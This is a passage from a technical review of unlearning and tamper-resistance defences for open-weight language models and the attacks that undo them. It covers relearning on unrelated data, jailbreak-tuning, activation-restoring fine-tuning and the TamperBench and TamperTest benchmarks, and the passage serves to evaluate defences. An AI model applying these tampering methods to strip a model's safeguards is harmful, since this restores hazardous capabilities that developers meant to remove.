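Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, likewise found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after RMU and another method, LLMU. Even without any training, rewording the question or putting five example questions in the prompt sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold.

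In tests like these, the "unrelated" data might overlap with the removed knowledge in a way the researchers missed. Deeb and Roger reduced this risk by choosing facts that no one could work out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They removed all these facts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, retrained it on 628 questions about them and tested it on 157 others. If the knowledge were gone, relearning the date of one event would not help the model date another.

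They tested RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. After the same retraining, the treated models reached at least 88% of the untreated model's accuracy on knowledge from the original training. Even when they applied RMU so forcefully that the model's accuracy on the material it was meant to keep fell to 25%, they could still recover most of the dates.

As a check, they ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen a set of randomly invented birthdays. After retraining on some of the birthdays, its accuracy on the rest never passed 31.2%, so learning some did not teach it the others. They also taught a model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them. Recovery was high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods. Knowledge that a model has only recently acquired may be easier to remove. If so, tests with invented facts make unlearning look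 more effective than it is.

Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model supplied by its developers. They divided the data used in the defence into subsets with little overlap, trained the model on some and tested it on the rest. After a wide search over learning rates and training lengths, they got the same accuracy as from fine-tuning the original model. RepNoise therefore failed both this test, which used harmful training data, and the one with 100 harmless examples.

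This procedure can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method concealed each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts would not expose the others. The procedure also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because no one can divide a skill into independent pieces.

Training on harmless examples doesn't always restore what a defence has suppressed. Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 harmless examples after each of five defences, including RMU, NPO and DPO. Average toxicity never rose by more than 0.06. These models were smaller than Zephyr, and the defences targeted a style of writing rather than factual knowledge, so this doesn't contradict Łucki and colleagues' result, but it does mean that recovery in one setting can't be assumed in another.

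Researchers are still working out why unrelated data brings back removed knowledge. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning makes the knowledge less likely to surface but leaves intact the part of the model's distribution that contains it. Data on a related topic can then strengthen that part without including any of the removed facts. The theory covers only knowledge that a model gained through fine-tuning, which excludes most of the knowledge considered hazardous. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points instead to syntax, the form of the sentences, as a cause. The effect also occurs outside language models. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studies it in models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities, and cites similar findings for image generators.

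### Willingness or knowledge

In defense of these methods, the RepNoise results could reasonably be read as showing that harmless training makes a model more willing to answer but restores no knowledge. Harmfulness scores measure whether a model complies, so they rise whenever it stops refusing. Training on ten examples of an obedient assistant raised the original Llama 2's harmfulness rating from 1.02 to 4.2, and those examples can't have taught it anything harmful.

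But the reply concedes that the RepNoise model could still write harmful answers. If RepNoise had removed what those answers depend on, making the model willing to answer would not have been enough to bring them back. The model might have pieced them together from ordinary knowledge, since many BeaverTails questions, such as the one about picking pockets, require no expertise. A harmfulness score doesn't show whether the model did this or used specifically harmful information that RepNoise had left in place.

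Tests with correct answers can distinguish a model's willingness to answer from its knowledge. A willing model that lacks the knowledge would have to guess, scoring about 25% on WMDP. The RMU model's score of 61.6% after fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples therefore reflects knowledge, as does TAR's recovery on the same benchmark. The results on held-out dates in Deeb and Roger's experiment are even stronger evidence, because Deeb and Roger also checked that the training questions did not give away the answers.

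*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* separates forgetting from refusal when training models that handle both images and text. One part of the method teaches the model to refuse, and another weakens its preference for the correct answer. Without the second part, the model still refused reliably but revealed more of the knowledge on multiple-choice questions. With both parts, its accuracy was 27.71% on a test that rotated the correct answer through all four positions.

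Image classifiers avoid the problem because they always output a label and can't refuse. Siddiqui and colleagues used various methods to make a classifier forget 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes, then trained it further on the retain set alone. With several methods, including a version of representation rerouting, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never been trained on those photographs stayed at about 50% after the same further training. The retain set could not have taught either classifier the missing labels, so the forgotten photographs must have left a trace in the first one's weights. The recovery was weaker when they replaced the retain set with new images of the same kinds, which suggests that further training on a model's original data revives more of what it learned alongside that data.

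## Which parts of the activations must change for removal to last?

Removal seems to last longer when it changes the parts of the activations that differ from fact to fact and leaves alone the parts that many texts share. Three recent methods use this principle: collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), minor component unlearning (MCU) and RepSelect. In tests, fine-tuning on related facts brought back much less knowledge after these methods than after RMU or gradient ascent, and general ability barely fell. But the fine-tuning data never contained the facts being tested. Of the three papers, only RepSelect's also tested the method on harmful habits, and it worked less well on one of them than on knowledge.

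### Dominant and minor components

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. The first component is the direction with the greatest variance, and the second has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to the first. Suppose a layer with two coordinates gives these activations for four sentences about dangerous biology:

| Sentence | Activation | Position along first component | Position along second component |
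|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, fact A | (5, 3) | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| Virus, fact B | (3, 5) | 5.66 | −1.41 |
| Bacterium, fact C | (−5, −3) | −5.66 | −1.41 |
| Bacterium, fact D | (−3, −5) | −5.66 | 1.41 |

The first component points along (1, 1) and the second along (1, −1). Their variances are 32 and 2, so the first accounts for 94% of the total variance. The first component separates viruses from bacteria, but only the second separates two facts about the same subject. High-variance components like the first are called dominant, and the many low-variance ones are called minor.

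*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu et al., 2026) found that a few components account for most of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a forget set. Unlearning with gradient ascent mainly changed these dominant components, and a fine-tuning attack often reversed more than 90% of that change. The attack reversed much less of the change in the minor components. RMU and several other methods showed the same pattern.

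Their explanation is that the attacker's data shares its dominant directions with the removed facts, so every training example helps to restore them. The minor components differ from text to text, so the pushes from different examples tend to cancel out. They estimate the recovery along each component as

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × training steps)

where c is a constant. In the example above, an attack that had reversed 90% of the change along the first component would have reversed only 13% along the second. Reaching 90% there would take 16 times as many steps.

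The formula assumes that training changes the weights only slightly. It also predicts when activations will return to their original values, but a fine-tuner only needs the right answers, and a model might learn to produce those from different activations.

### CIR: filtering each update

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion by studying weight updates. They calculated the update that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. It had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for forgetting that Madrid is the capital of Spain, so removing one fact would also damage the other. The activations just before the two answers were very similar.

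CIR filters both factors of a weight matrix's update, the input activation and the output gradient, before multiplying them:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations entering each feed-forward block, along with the gradients at its output.
2. Find the mean and the principal components of each.
3. On the next pass, remove the mean direction and the top 24 components from the activations, and the mean direction and the top 36 from the gradients.
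4. Compute the update from what remains, and find the components again after every pass through the data.

In the example, suppose facts A and B have the same output gradient. An unfiltered update from A's activation, (5, 3), would affect B 88% as strongly as A, because its dot product is 34 with A and 30 with B. Removing the dominant component leaves (1, −1), which has a dot product of 2 with A and −2 with B. The update no longer suppresses B along with A, but it needs a step 17 times as large to have the same effect on A.

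Sondej and Yang combined this filter with a new loss, called MLP breaking:

MLP-breaking loss = max(0, h′ · h) / average squared length of the original outputs

Here h and h′ are the original and current outputs of a feed-forward block. The loss resembles the one in representation rerouting but uses a dot product instead of a cosine. Adding a large vector at right angles to h lowers the cosine but not the dot product, so the new loss doesn't reward lengthening the activations.

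They tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B, using facts from 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. They stopped unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning it for 100 epochs on 80% of the facts and tested it on the other 20%, as Deeb and Roger had done. Unlearning took less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

Sondej and Yang report that, after the attack, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best baseline's lasting reduction in biology was at most 1.25 points. The ratios are large mostly because the baselines did so badly, even though Sondej and Yang let them raise the loss on Wikipedia text by 3%.

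They also conclude that disruptive unlearning doesn't last. Across 50 runs, knowledge removed before the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1% stayed removed, but most of the knowledge removed after that point came back. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may not apply to other models or data.

### MCU: filtering the loss

In MCU, Xiao and colleagues find the mean direction and the top components of the original model's activations on the forget set, then subtract them from the vectors that the loss compares. They removed 8 directions for biology and 32 for cybersecurity, including the mean direction.

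MLP breaking then only has to make the minor parts of h and h′ at right angles to each other. For fact A in the example, moving the activation from (5, 3) to (4, 4) is enough, because (4, 4) has no minor part. The activation still indicates a virus but not which fact. Ordinary MLP breaking would keep changing the activation, because the dot product of (4, 4) and (5, 3) is 32, not 0.

Xiao and colleagues used the same model, attack and question collections as Sondej and Yang, so their experiments also independently test CIR. The table includes sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the model so that the removal withstands small adverse changes to the weights. For general knowledge, the table gives the MMLU score after cybersecurity unlearning, then the score after biology unlearning.

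| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | Biology, before → after attack | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8%, 58.7% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4%, 60.3% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0%, 64.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3%, 64.9% |
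| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7%, 64.5% |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, MCU lowered the scores after the attack by only 3.8 and 1.3 points. CIR with SAM did better than CIR with MCU on cybersecurity, although Xiao and colleagues describe SAM's benefits as limited. CIR's effectiveness also depends on the loss used with it. When Xiao and colleagues combined CIR with RMU, the attack still brought the cybersecurity score back to 50.5%.

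The test sets were small. The biology set had about 29 questions, a fifth of 144, so MCU's 3.3-point advantage over CIR alone amounts to roughly one question. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many directions to remove based on scores after the same attack. With two directions removed instead of eight, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone.

Other results support their explanation more strongly. Removing 32 random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones left the cybersecurity score after the attack at 37.6%, about the same as with CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. On another model, Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to CIR lowered the scores after the attack by 5 to 10 points on all three datasets, including the one on dates of historical events.

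MCU also took more steps to bring the cybersecurity score down to about 24% (208, compared with 96 without it). The attack then raised the score to 32.6% with MCU and 38.9% without it.

### RepSelect: one filtered step

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, replaced repeated updates with a single large one:

1. Train a low-rank adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model displays the unwanted knowledge or behaviour.
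2. With the adapter attached, add up the gradients for making the forget set less likely, without applying them.
3. Weaken the 512 strongest directions in the total gradient for each weight matrix, on both the input and output sides.
4. Discard the adapter and apply the filtered gradient to the original weights, with a step small enough to keep the model's predictions on Wikipedia text close to the original ones.

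CIR deletes the dominant directions, whereas RepSelect shrinks each direction in proportion to its strength. Suppose a gradient has three directions with strengths 8, 4 and 2. Filtering one side reduces them all to 2, and filtering the other side as well gives 0.5, 1 and 2, so the direction that was strongest now contributes least.

They tested RepSelect on three models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. Three datasets covered knowledge (biology, cybersecurity and facts about famous people), and two covered habits (giving harmful answers about animal abuse and flattering the user). Each attack fine-tuned the model for 10 epochs on examples that didn't overlap with the test set, and they reported the worst result from any epoch. They measured the average probability the model gave each token of the unwanted answer, so these scores aren't comparable with multiple-choice accuracy.

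On biology, the original Llama-3.1-8B had an answer probability of 16.0%. RepSelect lowered it to 2.0%, and the attack raised it to 3.8%. With NPO, the best baseline, it was 13.7% before the attack and 14.8% after. RepSelect lowered the general-knowledge score only from 64.0% to 63.8%. After RepSelect, training on ordinary biology pages or Wikipedia raised the answer probability by at most 0.1 points, whereas training on 100 harmless examples had largely undone RepNoise.

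The limit on changes to ordinary predictions was so tight that most of the baselines removed little biology knowledge even before the attack. But RepSelect kept its advantage when Sondej and colleagues loosened the limit. At the loosest setting, its answer probability after the attack was 0.5%, while every baseline stayed above 11%. RepSelect also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 22 points at that setting, so severe disruption doesn't always make removal easy to reverse, although the CIR experiments had suggested that it does.

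The results for animal abuse were much weaker. RepSelect lowered Llama's probability of harmful answers from 15.6% to 12.8%, but the attack raised it to 17.8%, above its original level. Sondej and colleagues report a lasting reduction of 13% relative to an undefended model after the same attack. They argue that this reduction compounds over a 50-token answer, leaving about 0.1% of the original probability. But this figure is for one exact answer, and the model could write a different one that is just as harmful.

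The main results average the best 10 of 30 settings, which Sondej and colleagues selected using the same attack. They also reported results for each method's median setting, and RepSelect still performed much better than the other methods.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Representation-erasure preference optimization (REPO) is designed to remove a habit, the writing of toxic text. Sepahvand and colleagues start from pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of the same prompt. A small classifier reads each token's activation in the last layer and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from. The language model learns to make that impossible while keeping its original predictions on harmless text:

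total loss = α × change in predictions on harmless text − (1 − α) × classifier loss

The language model is trained to reduce this total, while the classifier is trained to reduce its own loss. If the classifier can only guess, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The language-model head uses only the last layer's activations, so if a toxic continuation and its harmless counterpart had identical activations, the model would make the same predictions after both.

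A classifier can be too simple to detect differences between activations. When Sepahvand and colleagues replaced a linear classifier with a two-layer one, the toxicity of the small version of GPT-2 after training fell from 0.136 to 0.102. The linear classifier had apparently missed some of the information.

They attacked the defended models by fine-tuning them on ten toxic examples for three epochs. The table compares REPO with DPO, which here trains the model to prefer the harmless text.

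| Model | Defence | Original toxicity | After defence | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | REPO | 0.281 | 0.116 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 Medium | DPO | 0.281 | 0.144 | 0.200 |
| Gemma 2B | REPO | 0.208 | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.208 | 0.146 | 0.169 |

REPO ended with the lowest toxicity, but mainly because it started lower. The attack raised GPT-2's toxicity by 0.053 with REPO and 0.056 with DPO, and Gemma's by 0.025 with REPO and 0.023 with DPO. But on a separate set of prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's toxicity rose less with REPO (0.088) than with DPO (0.133). Training on harmless examples had almost no effect on REPO, though the paper gives the number of examples as both 1,000 and 100. Gemma's general-knowledge score was 41.8% before REPO and 42.2% after.

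### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that a defence changes activations could try to change them back. Xiao and colleagues tried this attack by training each unlearned model to reproduce the original model's feed-forward activations on 80% of the facts. They then tested the model on the remaining 20%.

| Method | Cybersecurity, before → after attack | Biology, before → after attack |
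|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2% → 58.6% | 35.1% → 64.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 19.1% → 35.8% | 20.5% → 31.8% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.8% → 28.7% | 23.9% → 28.0% |

This is a stress test rather than a realistic attack, because anyone who has the original model doesn't need to repair the unlearned one. It gives the attacker more resources than the ordinary test does, but it wasn't consistently more effective. Against CIR with MCU, it recovered less cybersecurity knowledge than ordinary fine-tuning (28.7% versus 31.6%) and slightly more biology knowledge (28.0% versus 26.4%). If minor components are specific to individual facts, restoring them for one set of facts would help little in recovering another. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen if the attacker's data contained the missing facts.

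Sondej and colleagues gave their attacker knowledge of RepSelect's filter. In one attack, the attacker applied the filter to its fine-tuning updates to concentrate them where RepSelect had made its changes. In another, it removed the 512 strongest directions from its updates entirely. On Llama's biology knowledge, these attacks reached answer probabilities of 2.3% and 2.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 3.3% and 3.8% in the same tests. This is expected, because the filter discards most of the signal that makes fine-tuning fast. Neither attack tried to reproduce the original activations.

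Sepahvand and colleagues tried two attacks that left the weights unchanged. The first added text to the prompt, chosen to make the defended model's activations resemble the original model's. It raised the toxicity of GPT-2 defended with DPO from 0.224 to 0.660, but with REPO only from 0.206 to 0.208. The second attack removed the average change that the defence had made to the activations in each layer. It raised the toxicity of GPT-2 defended with REPO to 0.308, so part of the defence lay in a single direction per layer. The second attack had almost no effect on Gemma.

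The results for MCU, RepSelect and REPO all come from the teams that created them, as did the first favourable results for RepNoise and TAR. Xiao and colleagues ran an outside test of CIR, but they used its creators' question sets and the same kind of attack. They didn't check whether changes to data order or training code would weaken CIR, as Qi and colleagues had found with the older defences.

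### Should noise go into the largest directions?

RepNoise suggests applying noise only to the largest singular directions of the activations, on the expectation that they hold the most important information. MCU and RepSelect instead avoid the dominant directions.

The two approaches partly reflect different ideas of what is important. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Sondej and colleagues found that the top ten directions accounted for 19.3% of the variance on hazardous biology and 4.5% on ordinary biology, a ratio of 4.3. For directions ranked 300 to 400, the ratio was 1.4. The dominant directions are therefore better at distinguishing hazardous from ordinary text, even though Sondej and colleagues describe the minor ones as more specific to the forget set. The minor directions seem to hold details of individual facts. For example, the sentences that most strongly activated one of them were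 about a laboratory system for a particular virus strain.

Noise in the dominant directions might therefore disrupt harmful behaviour across a whole category, which is RepNoise's aim. But any examples from that category could help a fine-tuner restore those directions. Noise in the minor directions would obscure the facts but leave the category recognisable, so a fine-tuner would have to get the facts from somewhere else. This may be why RepSelect is much better at preventing the recovery of biology knowledge than at preventing harmful answers about animal abuse. Sondej and Yang had warned that CIR's filter might not work well for removing habits, because the relevant activations are common to many texts.

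The suggestions are easier to reconcile if harmless text also counts in deciding which directions are "largest". The currently recommended version of RepSelect ranks directions by their strength on the retain set instead of the forget set. It can still change a direction that is strong in harmful text if that direction is weak in harmless text. In the RepSelect paper's comparison of variants, this version was the best or close to the best after attack on every model and dataset. A version of RepNoise could choose its directions in the same way.

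If "largest" means only the greatest variance on harmful text, the conflict remains, and the evidence supports avoiding those directions when the goal is to remove knowledge. RepNoise may already change mostly these directions, though it wasn't designed to. Its noise loss depends on the squared distances between activations, and in the four-sentence example, 94% of the average squared distance comes from the dominant component. That could help explain why its effects were so easy to reverse, but neither Xiao and colleagues nor Sondej and colleagues tested RepNoise.

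## How do the methods compare under the same tests, and what makes a test sound?

None of the defences tested against a shared set of attacks reliably withstood them. TAR came closest, but partly because it had damaged the model. Two benchmarks published in 2026, TamperBench and TamperTest, compare several of the methods directly, but neither included RepNoise. The best common test of RepNoise is still the smaller comparison by Che and colleagues, in which tampering undid most of the method's effect. The two benchmarks also show that the ranking of the defences changed with the attacks used.

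### TamperBench

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues test 21 models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds train the model on harmless text, and three train it on harmful answers, which in one case are translated into French. Another three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful answers together with wording that encourages it to comply. The last kind leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the vectors that the model receives as input.

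Each pairing of a model and a fine-tuning attack had 40 trials with different training settings. The reported result is the most harmful one among the trials that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. This check used only 140 questions to save computation. A score of 44% on 140 questions has a standard error of about four points, so the 10% limit is only a rough filter.

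In an earlier version of the benchmark, every model's worst-case StrongREJECT score exceeded 0.68. The models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which Hossain and colleagues used the weights each defence's creators released. The defences were representation rerouting, contrastive learning, TAR, latent adversarial training (LAT) and ReFAT. LAT disturbs the model's activations during safety training, and ReFAT simulates an attack that removes the model's tendency to refuse.

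In the revised version, the undefended model averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, the model trained with contrastive learning 0.70 and the TAR model 0.41. Rerouting did not help preserve refusals. After malicious tampering, the models with rerouting, contrastive learning, LAT and ReFAT refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model and 38% for the TAR model.

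TAR's extra refusals explain only part of its lower score, because StrongREJECT also rates the quality of the answers. If TAR's answers had been as good as the undefended model's, its score would have been about 0.52, so the further drop to 0.41 probably reflects worse answers. This estimate is rough because the refusal rates and the overall scores come from different graders. The TAR model performed poorly even before any attack, scoring 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the other defended models scored at least 40%. It gave no answer letter in 22% of its responses, but a grader that accepted answers without a letter raised its score only to 24%.

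### How a stronger attack changed the ranking

The earlier version of TamperBench named contrastive learning as the leading defence. Contrastive learning lowered the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks by 0.25, from 0.77 to 0.52, and largely preserved the model's abilities. In the revised version, the advantage was only 0.06.

The attacks were stronger in the later version. In the earlier one, only 2% of the jailbreak-tuning data was harmful, because the technique's inventors had designed it to get past the filters of a company's fine-tuning service. An attacker who has downloaded the weights faces no such filters, so Hossain and colleagues switched to entirely harmful data. They also increased the ordinary harmful attacks from 64 examples to 1,350. Other differences between the versions, such as the choice of grader, may explain some of the change in results, but the simplest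 explanation is that contrastive learning delays weak attacks and does little against strong ones.

The earlier results already suggested this. Contrastive learning lowered the average score by 0.25 but the worst-case score by only 0.01, so an attacker who tried every method would have done about as well as against the undefended model. The less favourable revised result is more credible because Simko, who led the work on the contrastive defence, also co-wrote TamperBench.

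### Defences applied from scratch

Testing a defended model's released weights shows how that copy behaves, but not whether the defence works when someone else applies it. Hossain and colleagues therefore wrote or adapted code for seven defences and ran a quick check on each.

| Defence | What it does | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Limits how much one step of harmful training can achieve | Low-rank fine-tuning of Llama 2 | Harmfulness 0.18 without the defence, 0.03 with it |
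| Contrastive learning | Groups harmful activations together | Automated prompt attack on Llama 3.1 | Success rate 15% without, 5% with |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into more predictable text | Low-rank fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 | Harmfulness 0.58 without, 0.37 with |
| RSN-Tune | Trains only neurons linked to safety | Harmless fine-tuning | No improvement found |
| SDD | Trains the model to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text | Fine-tuning on 10 examples | Resisted the attack |
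| T-Vaccine | Disturbs selected layers during safety training | Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 10% harmful data | 7% of answers harmful |
| TAR | Rehearses attacks | Five fine-tuning attacks on Llama 3 | Average harmfulness 0.760 without, 0.717 with |

These checks show that most of the code has an effect, but they are much weaker than the full benchmark, so the favourable numbers are little evidence of durability. The result for RSN-Tune isn't necessarily due to a coding error, since the original code gave no improvement either.

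Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered the MMLU-Pro scores of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models from about 40% to 8%, which is no better than guessing among ten options. The CTRL model kept repeating an answer from one of the worked examples in the prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data had the same effect, so CTRL's rewriting did not cause the drop. The T-Vaccine paper measured side effects only after fine-tuning the model for a harmless task, which can miss damage to the model as released.

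TAR's results also depend on which code a tester uses. The version of TAR in the T-Vaccine code simulates an attack of one step, whereas the original simulates 64, so a comparison using the T-Vaccine version would not be a fair test of TAR.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

Most tests measure a model before and after an attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this hides how long a defence lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 steps gives better protection than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore measure two things every 100 steps. Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The two are multiplied to give a score for each point in the attack:

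tamper resistance at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be averages over the 500 steps of the attack.

For example, suppose an attack leaves a model's capability at 0.6 but cuts its safety from 0.7 to 0.3, so their product falls from 0.42 to 0.18. The product averages 0.37 over the attack if the drop happens suddenly at step 400, and 0.20 if it happens at step 50.

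Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, including three defended versions of Llama 3.

| Model | Tamper resistance integral |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, undefended | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Only TAR's result clearly differs from the undefended Llama model's. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size of the attack, the undefended model's score moved by 0.022, which is more than the difference between its score and that of either LAT or rerouting. They conclude that rankings are stable because the full range of scores is much wider than 0.022, but that doesn't establish the order of models whose scores are close together. The undefended model is also a later release than the one the defences were applied to.

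TAR scored low because its capability averaged only 0.144 over the attack. Its safety averaged 0.917, meaning it got about 92% of the questions wrong. Guessing on four-option questions would get only 75% wrong, so the TAR model must often have failed to give a usable answer, as it did in TamperBench. The score multiplies safety by capability, so these failures don't earn a high score.

The measure also ignores how much biology a model knew to begin with, so a model that never knew much can score well with no defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3-Mini may have come first because of its carefully chosen synthetic training data, but they didn't test this. Rerouting is also at a disadvantage, because its creators designed it to disrupt harmful answers, not to erase knowledge of biology.

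### What a sound test needs

The result of a fine-tuning attack depends heavily on chance, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Suppose an attack succeeds in one run out of five, depending only on the random seed. A tester who runs it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail and declaring the defence sound, but an attacker who makes ten independent runs has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

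By the same arithmetic, a tester needs to see 14 straight failures to bring the chance of missing such an attack below 5%. Few teams do nearly that many runs, and neither TamperBench nor TamperTest reports repeating its attacks with different seeds.

Testers also have to search over training settings, as a real attacker would. TamperBench's 40 trials vary the learning rate, training length, prompt format and other settings. TamperTest uses one learning rate, and all its attacks update every weight. TAR was trained to resist that kind of attack, but was known to be weak against low-rank adapters. In the earlier TamperBench results, harmful fine-tuning with low-rank adapters did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of the 21 models, so leaving out low-rank attacks makes defences look better than they are.

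Some attack settings affect the results more than others. When Hossain and colleagues let the search use two more optimisers, the attack on Llama 3.1 didn't improve. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 increased the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody yet knows in general which settings a test must include. This is a problem for benchmark designers because testing every setting is impractical.

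Picking the best of 40 trials biases the result, because the top score is partly due to luck. Testers can correct for this by scoring the chosen model again on new questions. Searching over a defence's settings creates the same bias. Hossain and colleagues did this for Booster and the short version of TAR, choosing settings by each defended model's score after an attack. This is fair to the defence as long as the final test uses attacks that played no part in the choice.

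A test should run the attack with at least two independent training programs. Errors in the original code made both RepNoise and TAR look more durable than they were, and in both cases outside researchers exposed the problem by changing how the attack ran. A widely used trainer is a sensible choice for the second program because most people who download a model will use one.

Harmless data belongs in the test because it shows whether ordinary users will remove the safeguard by accident. Since this data doesn't teach harmful abilities, it can also reveal any that the defence has only hidden. In the earlier TamperBench results, training on harmless text brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to average harmfulness scores between 0.41 and 0.62. Qwen3-8B reached only 0.34, although it was about as vulnerable as the others to malicious training.

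A sound test also checks that the attacked model is still capable, because a model that complies with everything but has lost its abilities is unlikely to help anyone do harm. Without the limit on lost ability, the most harmful version of the ReFAT model scored zero on MMLU-Pro, down from 40%. Evaluators can also mistake a model's incompetence for a successful defence. After tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored lower for harmfulness than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.76 against 0.84) because its answers were worse, though it refused about as rarely.

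Some tests of general ability don't detect this damage. Across 48 pairings of models and attacks, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and programming usually fell when MMLU-Pro scores did. Scores on a simpler programming test and on WMDP tracked MMLU-Pro less closely, and scores on a test of biology research skills were unrelated to it. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several tests.

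For published weights, the main result should be the worst case, though the average is also worth reporting as a rough guide to how much effort an attacker would waste. Even the worst case found in testing is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Che and colleagues make this point about prompt-based tests, and it also applies to tampering, since the next attacker may try something the testers didn't.

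Finally, a claim that a removal resists fine-tuning means little unless it states how much fine-tuning was tested, and the number of steps is a poor measure of that. TamperTest's 500 steps cover at most 8.2 million tokens, but a larger batch could cover several times as many in the same number of steps. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, computation and effort as competing measures. They add that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If so, getting the data may be the attacker's main difficulty, and no one has established how hard that is.

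### Models that never saw the material

A test also needs a baseline for the defended model. Comparing it with an undefended model shows whether the defence had any effect. Models that never learned the material are rare, but they show how long it takes to learn when a model has no hidden knowledge of it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, after filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as the defences applied after training did. The fine-tuning did improve their knowledge, but *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes it as still well below that of a model trained on unfiltered data.

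This sets a demanding standard for removal, which RMU is far from meeting. A model treated with RMU recovered most of its biology score after training on ten examples. The comparison is imperfect, though. The filter also removed many harmless documents, so a filtered model may relearn slowly partly because it lacks the ordinary biology that would help it understand the hazardous kind.

The method's own creators reported the resistance figures, so the figures need the same caution as the early results for TAR. Casper and colleagues report that filtering elsewhere worked for broad scientific fields but not for narrower scientific topics or simple habits such as toxicity. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish enough to check.

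O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could use relevant documents in the prompt to answer questions about biological threats. Adding representation rerouting or a similar method helped against this, but no combination they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. But a developer has to do it before training, so it can't repair a model that already exists. RepNoise and the other methods therefore remain attractive, despite their results.

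### Claimed and measured resistance

Casper and colleagues compared developers' claims about their defences with other researchers' findings. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences last for several hundred training steps, and attackers can undo most safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps.

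The gap is real but somewhat smaller than it looks, because one figure counts steps and the other counts examples. With eight examples per step, 400 steps use 3,200 examples. Hossain and colleagues describe both figures as steps, which makes the gap look wider. TAR is a clearer example because Tamirisa and colleagues reduced their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds after the outside tests.

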